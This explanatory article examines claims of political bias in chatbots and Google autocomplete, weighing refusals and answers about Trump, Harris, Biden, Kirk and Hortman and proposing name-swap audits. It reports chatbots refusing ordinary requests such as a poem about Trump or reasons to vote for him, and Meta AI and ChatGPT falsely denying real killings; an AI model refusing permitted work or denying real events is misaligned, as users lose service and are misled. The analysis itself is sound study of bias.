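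The reason given in the refusal that AllSides received was Trump's association with "divisive and controversial actions or statements", not a rule against poems about politicians. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never created a rule or training to avoid Trump. Semafor suggested that human raters had marked down incendiary answers, and that so much online writing about Trump is hostile that the model had learned to avoid him as well. The bias would then be an unintentional effect of salience and post-training together, but a user who wanted a poem about Trump would still have received worse service.

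When Brookings, a Washington think tank, checked again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the poem about Trump. Other answers still differed in a way that a count of refusals would have missed. When asked whether each man was a good president, ChatGPT began both answers with a statement of neutrality, then listed some of Biden's "notable accomplishments" and none of Trump's.

### After the shooting in Butler

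Two weeks after a gunman wounded Trump in July 2024, users noticed that Google's autocomplete wasn't suggesting searches about the attack. The Associated Press' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) describes screenshots of searches for "attempted assassination of tr". Google suggested the attempts on Harry Truman and Gerald Ford, but not the one on Trump. Trump's son Donald Jr. accused the company of interfering in the election to help Kamala Harris, and posts making similar claims received more than a million likes and shares.

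Google's explanation for autocomplete, which isn't a chatbot, was a general rule, as with Gemini's refusal to discuss the shooting. Google told the Associated Press that it blocks predictions about hypothetical assassination attempts, and that its systems were already out of date before the shooting, so they couldn't account for the real attempt to kill Trump.

Roger Marshall (2024), a Republican senator, asked Google why its protections had allowed the suggestion about Truman. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the media, added that hardly anyone had been searching for the Truman attempt. Google's account can answer Marshall's question, because a filter that allows suggestions about well-known historical attacks and blocks those about hypothetical ones would allow Truman, a Democrat, and Ford, a Republican, but would treat an attack newer than its data as hypothetical.

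Nobody had shot at Biden, so swapping in his name would not have tested this explanation. A swap could test a second complaint, that typing "president donald" brought up Donald Duck instead of Trump. Fortune (2024) got no suggestions for President Biden either. Google told PolitiFact's Cercone and Swann (2024) that typing "President Ba" had produced "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama.

Cercone and Swann got results similar to the screenshots on July 29 and 30, when Google was already rolling out changes. Complete searches for Trump and the shooting returned relevant results throughout. Search experts told the Associated Press they saw no sign of manipulation, but two of them said it would be extremely difficult for outsiders to prove bias in such a system. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't fully verify Google's explanation.

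Users made a similar complaint about Meta AI. In one screenshot, the chatbot declined to discuss the attempt on Trump's life and then gave a detailed answer about Harris's campaign. The questions differed in topic as well as name, so this was not a name swap. A fair comparison would have asked about both candidates' campaigns. In another exchange, Meta AI called the shooting "a fictional event", which was false regardless of what it would have said about Harris.

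In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan (2024), Meta's head of global policy, explained that the company had programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting because early reports of breaking news are unreliable. In a few cases the chatbot answered anyway and denied that the attack had happened. Kaplan denied any bias but said that Meta should have updated the responses sooner.

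Three PolitiFact staff members later sent Meta AI the prompts from the screenshots, and all three received a summary of the shooting. The chatbot also wrongly told one of them that Harris had not announced a campaign. Their results don't discredit the screenshots, because Meta was changing the chatbot's answers at about the same time.

A rule against discussing a recent attack can make a chatbot refuse far more questions about one politician than another, even if the rule names neither. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about the attack and answers everything else. If 30% of the questions about Trump in a given week concern the attack, and none of those about Harris do, the chatbot will refuse 30% of the questions about Trump and none of those about Harris.

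Google's filter covered political violence in general, whereas Meta wrote its rule for one event. Whether Meta's rule was even-handed depends on what the company would have done after an attack on a Democrat. A tester could have looked for evidence in June 2025 by asking Meta AI about the murder of Melissa Hortman.

### Alexa's missing override

In September 2024 a viral video showed a woman asking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa declined to answer, but gave reasons when asked the same about Harris. According to FOX Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*, Fox News Digital repeated the Trump question and got another refusal, worded differently. The fact-checking service VERIFY also confirmed the difference, which Amazon called "an error that was quickly fixed".

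Amazon later gave congressional staff a more specific explanation, which FOX Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes to a source familiar with the briefing. Employees had written manual overrides that made Alexa decline to give reasons to vote for Trump or Biden, but they had not added one for Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate in July. A *Washington Post* report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, traces the answer about Harris to software that Amazon added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate.

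This is one of the clearest cases of a double standard, because the tester changed only the name, others reproduced the result, and the company identified a cause. It also shows how much a result can depend on which politicians are compared. A tester would have found a serious gap in how Alexa treated Trump and Harris, but none between Trump and Biden.

Over 43 days, users asked Alexa 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris, so far more people encountered the refusal than the endorsement.

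### What chatbots said about Charlie Kirk's killing

After Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, reporters from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to name a "recent assassination in the U.S. motivated by right-wing ideology". Their article, *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’*, reports that all three named Kirk's murder, although Utah officials and charging documents had described the accused man as left-leaning. Gemini also wrongly dated the September killing to the first half of the year.

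The question was leading because it assumed a recent right-wing assassination, and Kirk's was the most prominent recent assassination of any kind. ChatGPT named Kirk's assassination but added that investigators had not confirmed a right-wing motive. The headline says the chatbots claimed that Kirk's killer was right-wing, and it omits that caveat. Asking what investigators had said about the motive would have been a fairer test of what the models would tell an ordinary user.

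The reporters also asked about left-wing violence, which comes closer to a name swap. Perplexity's answers classified Hortman's murder as right-wing violence but included the caveat that authorities had not clearly categorized the attempts on Trump's life as left-wing. Different evidence about the attackers could justify this difference, but the Washington Free Beacon points out that the ideology of the man accused of killing Hortman was also unclear, and Perplexity's answers included no similar caveat about him. This is better evidence of a double standard than the answers about Kirk.

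ChatGPT described left-wing assassinations as "exceptionally rare" in recent US history. The Washington Free Beacon disputes this, citing a Center for Strategic and International Studies study that found left-wing terrorism outpaced right-wing terrorism in 2025 for the first time in three decades. That finding is a good reason not to call left-wing violence in general rare in 2025, but the study counts many attacks that weren't assassinations. The finding also implies that right-wing terrorism had been at least as common as left-wing terrorism for most of the previous 30 years.

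The article doesn't give the number of times the reporters queried each chatbot. Google said its engineers could not reproduce Gemini's first answer, and Gemini later named Hortman's murder instead of Kirk's. Perplexity corrected its answer after the reporters asked for comment. The companies may have fixed the answers, the chatbots may have found newer articles, or the first answers may have been unusual. Repeating the queries several times before and after asking for comment could have narrowed down the explanations.

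The Media Research Center (2026) asked ChatGPT about Kirk's assassination on four consecutive days in December 2025, and ChatGPT repeatedly denied that it had happened. The similar answers make a fluke unlikely, but the group reports no comparison with a Democratic victim such as Hortman. If ChatGPT had also denied her murder, an old knowledge cutoff would have been a better explanation than politics.

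The Media Research Center notes that ChatGPT cited reports about recent US strikes on suspected drug boats, so it could look up at least some news. Asking about Kirk and Hortman with web search on and then off would have shown whether the search or the name made the difference.

### One-word verdicts on presidents

The Media Research Center had published a more systematic test in July 2025. *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025), on the group's news site NewsBusters, describes how researchers asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether each of 25 past and present leaders was good at the job. Only the leader's name and title changed between prompts.

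| Chatbot | Answer for Trump | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | No | "No" for nobody else, including Stalin and Mao |
| ChatGPT | No | "No" for Stalin, Nicolás Maduro and Donald Tusk; "complex" for Mao |
| Grok | No | "No" for every left-of-center world leader; favorable to Reagan and several right-wing leaders |
| DeepSeek | A word such as "controversial" | Refused to answer about Xi and Mao |
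| Claude, Copilot and Gemini | A word such as "subjective" or "divisive" | Mostly similar words for other leaders |

Meta AI provides the best evidence for the group's claim. Its only "No" went to Trump, which would happen 4% of the time if each of the 25 leaders were equally likely to get it. ChatGPT also answered "No" for Trump, while using milder words for Biden and Obama. But Grok's answers don't fit the headline about "woke AI", because it also rejected every left-of-center leader. The other four chatbots didn't answer "No" for Trump.

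One of ChatGPT's four negative answers may be the result of an error in the test. The article calls Tusk the president of Poland, but he was its prime minister, and the list of leaders tested includes the actual president, Andrzej Duda. If the researchers asked whether Tusk was a good president, "No" was a defensible answer.

The researchers published their template, their list of names and the three dates on which they ran the test, so anyone can repeat it. They don't report how many times they asked about each leader. If they asked only once for each of the 175 combinations of chatbot and leader, some odd results would be bound to occur by chance. The one-word format also hides how close a model was to giving a milder answer. Meta AI, for instance, added after its "No" that the judgment depends on individual perspectives.

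None of this shows that the chatbots considered Trump worse than Stalin. A model may answer "No" for a recent president because its training data contains many blunt opinions about him, and "complex" for Mao because historians have written about him at length. Asking the model to compare Trump and Stalin directly would be a better test.

### The "greatest threat" headline

In *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler*, Gabriela Pariseau (September 2026) reported another Media Research Center test. The headline is stronger than her opening sentence, which puts Trump "among the greatest threats to democracy". Fox News ran a third version, in which ChatGPT placed Trump alongside Vladimir Putin.

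OpenAI replied that such an answer "shouldn't happen and is not how the model is trained to behave". It also repeated that ChatGPT is objective by default, a commitment it made when it published its own bias test in 2025. Pariseau points out that OpenAI did not deny the findings. OpenAI conceded that the answer was a fault, but did not concede that ChatGPT gives it often.

Flood (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin as top threats* that the results differed after Fox News Digital contacted OpenAI. As with Perplexity, the change could reflect a correction or ordinary variation between tries. Comparing Trump with Hitler or Putin also can't reveal a bias between American parties. A tester looking for that bias would have to ask how great a threat each recent Democratic president had posed, using the same wording and as many repeats.

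### Senators and hate speech

Wynton Hall, who has written a book arguing that AI is biased against conservatives, asked Gemini which US senators had made statements that violate its hate speech policies. Murray (2026), in *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy, zero Democrats*, reports that Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. Fox News Digital reviewed a screen recording, so there is little doubt that Gemini gave this answer once, but Murray mentions no repeat runs. Google did not immediately reply to the outlet.

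Hall's question let Gemini choose the names, so it was not a name swap. A one-sided list could mean that Gemini applied the policy unevenly or that the senators had said different things. Gemini cited Marsha Blackburn for describing transgender identity as a harmful cultural influence. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to make such remarks, so a policy that protects gender identity will apply to more Republicans even if the model enforces it consistently. Conservatives may reasonably object to such a policy, but they would be objecting to the rule rather than to unequal enforcement.

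Some of Gemini's answer did not fit the question. Hall had asked about statements, but Gemini cited Tom Cotton for cosponsoring a bill on transgender athletes.

Murray contrasts the result with violent rhetoric from two Democrats, one of whom said that Trump needed to be "eliminated" and soon apologized. Neither was a US senator, so a correct answer from Gemini could not have included them. Their remarks were also about political opponents rather than a protected group, so they are better examples of possible threats than of hate speech.

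A name-swap audit could test Hall's suspicion. The tester would attribute the same invented remark to a Republican senator in one chat and a Democratic senator in another, then ask the model whether the remark broke the policy. Some of the remarks should be hostile to groups that lean Republican, such as evangelical Christians, because a model that treats both senators alike might still enforce the rule more strictly when some groups are insulted than when others are.

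### Claims that chatbots protect Trump

Critics of Trump have made the opposite complaint. In 2026 one blogger asked several chatbots about the most corrupt or destructive actions of American presidents. Claude's list of corrupt actions included some by Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton but none by Trump. In answers about damage to democracy, Claude and ChatGPT described Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election without naming him. The blogger concluded that the models were avoiding Trump's name.

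This claim has the same weaknesses as many of those from the right. The blogger reports seeing the pattern on every attempt but doesn't say how many attempts there were, and the questions were not a name swap. The complaint also rests largely on Trump's second term, which a model with an old knowledge cutoff would know little about. Researchers could check the claim by describing the same conduct in every prompt, attributing it to either Trump or another president, and counting how often the answer repeats the name.

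When the blogger repeated the test, the pattern mostly disappeared. Only DeepSeek still left out Trump's name, and ChatGPT would now call him a bad president. The average score ChatGPT gave Trump's second term had also dropped from 57.6 out of 100 to 37 under pressure from the user, and later tries gave 37 and 48. Someone could have used either of the first two scores to accuse ChatGPT of bias, for Trump with 57.6 or against him with 37. The blogger published the failed repeat, which is unusual in such cases.

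Even-handed results rarely become news by themselves. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* includes one, from a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. They asked each question three times in new chats and published the individual answers. When asked to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. The exception was Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

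Arya's answers varied for 42.5% of the questions when each was asked three times, so a single screenshot can mislead. Most chatbots leaned left on the quizzes as a whole, so equal ratings for the two parties don't show that a model is neutral on policy.

### Missouri's demands

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, acted on such a claim by sending demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His evidence was their chatbots' answers to a prompt asking them to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* accuses four chatbots of giving misleading answers but names only three, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, as ranking Trump last.

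Any ranking puts someone last, but if the three chatbots had ranked the five presidents at random and independently, all three would have put Trump last less than 1% of the time (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the agreement doesn't show that the companies arranged it, since their models learn from much of the same text. It also doesn't show that the ranking was wrong. Bailey cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the agreements he brokered between Israel and Arab states. Others would give more weight to his rhetoric at home, and the prompt didn't specify which should count.

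Bailey argued under Missouri's consumer protection law that the companies might be deceiving customers by advertising their chatbots as neutral. He also suggested that they could lose a federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content. In his letters, he demanded internal records on how the companies select or censor what goes into their models, and an explanation of whether they train their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently.

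In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two legal scholars rejected the argument. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said a state's power to enforce consumer law doesn't entitle it to threaten an investigation to change how a company's products describe Trump. The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its political views.

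Evelyn Douek of Stanford called it "performatively ridiculous" to treat such a ranking as fraud. She also warned that Bailey might not need to win in court, because the demand could expose embarrassing internal messages or persuade companies to appease him. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond.

Bailey's selection of companies was open to the same charge of unequal treatment. He sent no letter to Musk's xAI, Platformer notes, although Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler" and advocated violence. Missouri had also been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which accused the federal government of pressuring social networks to remove lawful posts. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which did not receive a letter.)

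The consumer protection argument would be stronger if a company promised equal treatment and its records showed that it had deliberately trained a model to protect only one party's politicians from threats. The promise would be a factual claim about the product, whereas a ranking of presidents is an opinion. The Missouri letters included requests for records that might reveal such training, but the ranking gave little reason to suspect it.

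### The federal order on "woke AI"

The White House instead used government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", seeks to limit federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, but it gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to change their models for everyone.

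Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a model that explains those ideas accurately might fail a neutrality test. Brookings also says perfect neutrality is impossible, because the training text contains political views and even a moderate position is a political one. Supporters of the order can reply that a government shouldn't buy a product that favors one party, and that a standard can be useful even if no model meets it perfectly.

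In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how vendors should comply. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December.

The pressure had not visibly moved most chatbots to the right by late 2025. Brookings compared its quiz results with earlier ones and found a noticeable shift only in Grok, and only on one of the two quizzes. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had intervened openly. In July 2025, after Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version answered that the biggest threat was low birth rates. This shows that a company can quickly change a specific political answer, so suspicions of deliberate bias aren't absurd, even though the explanations for Alexa and Google's autocomplete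 involved outdated rules.

Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. It also criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing too little about their own tests, although Anthropic released the prompts from its paired test in November 2025. Without an agreed test, a federal agency and a vendor could cite different prompts and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.
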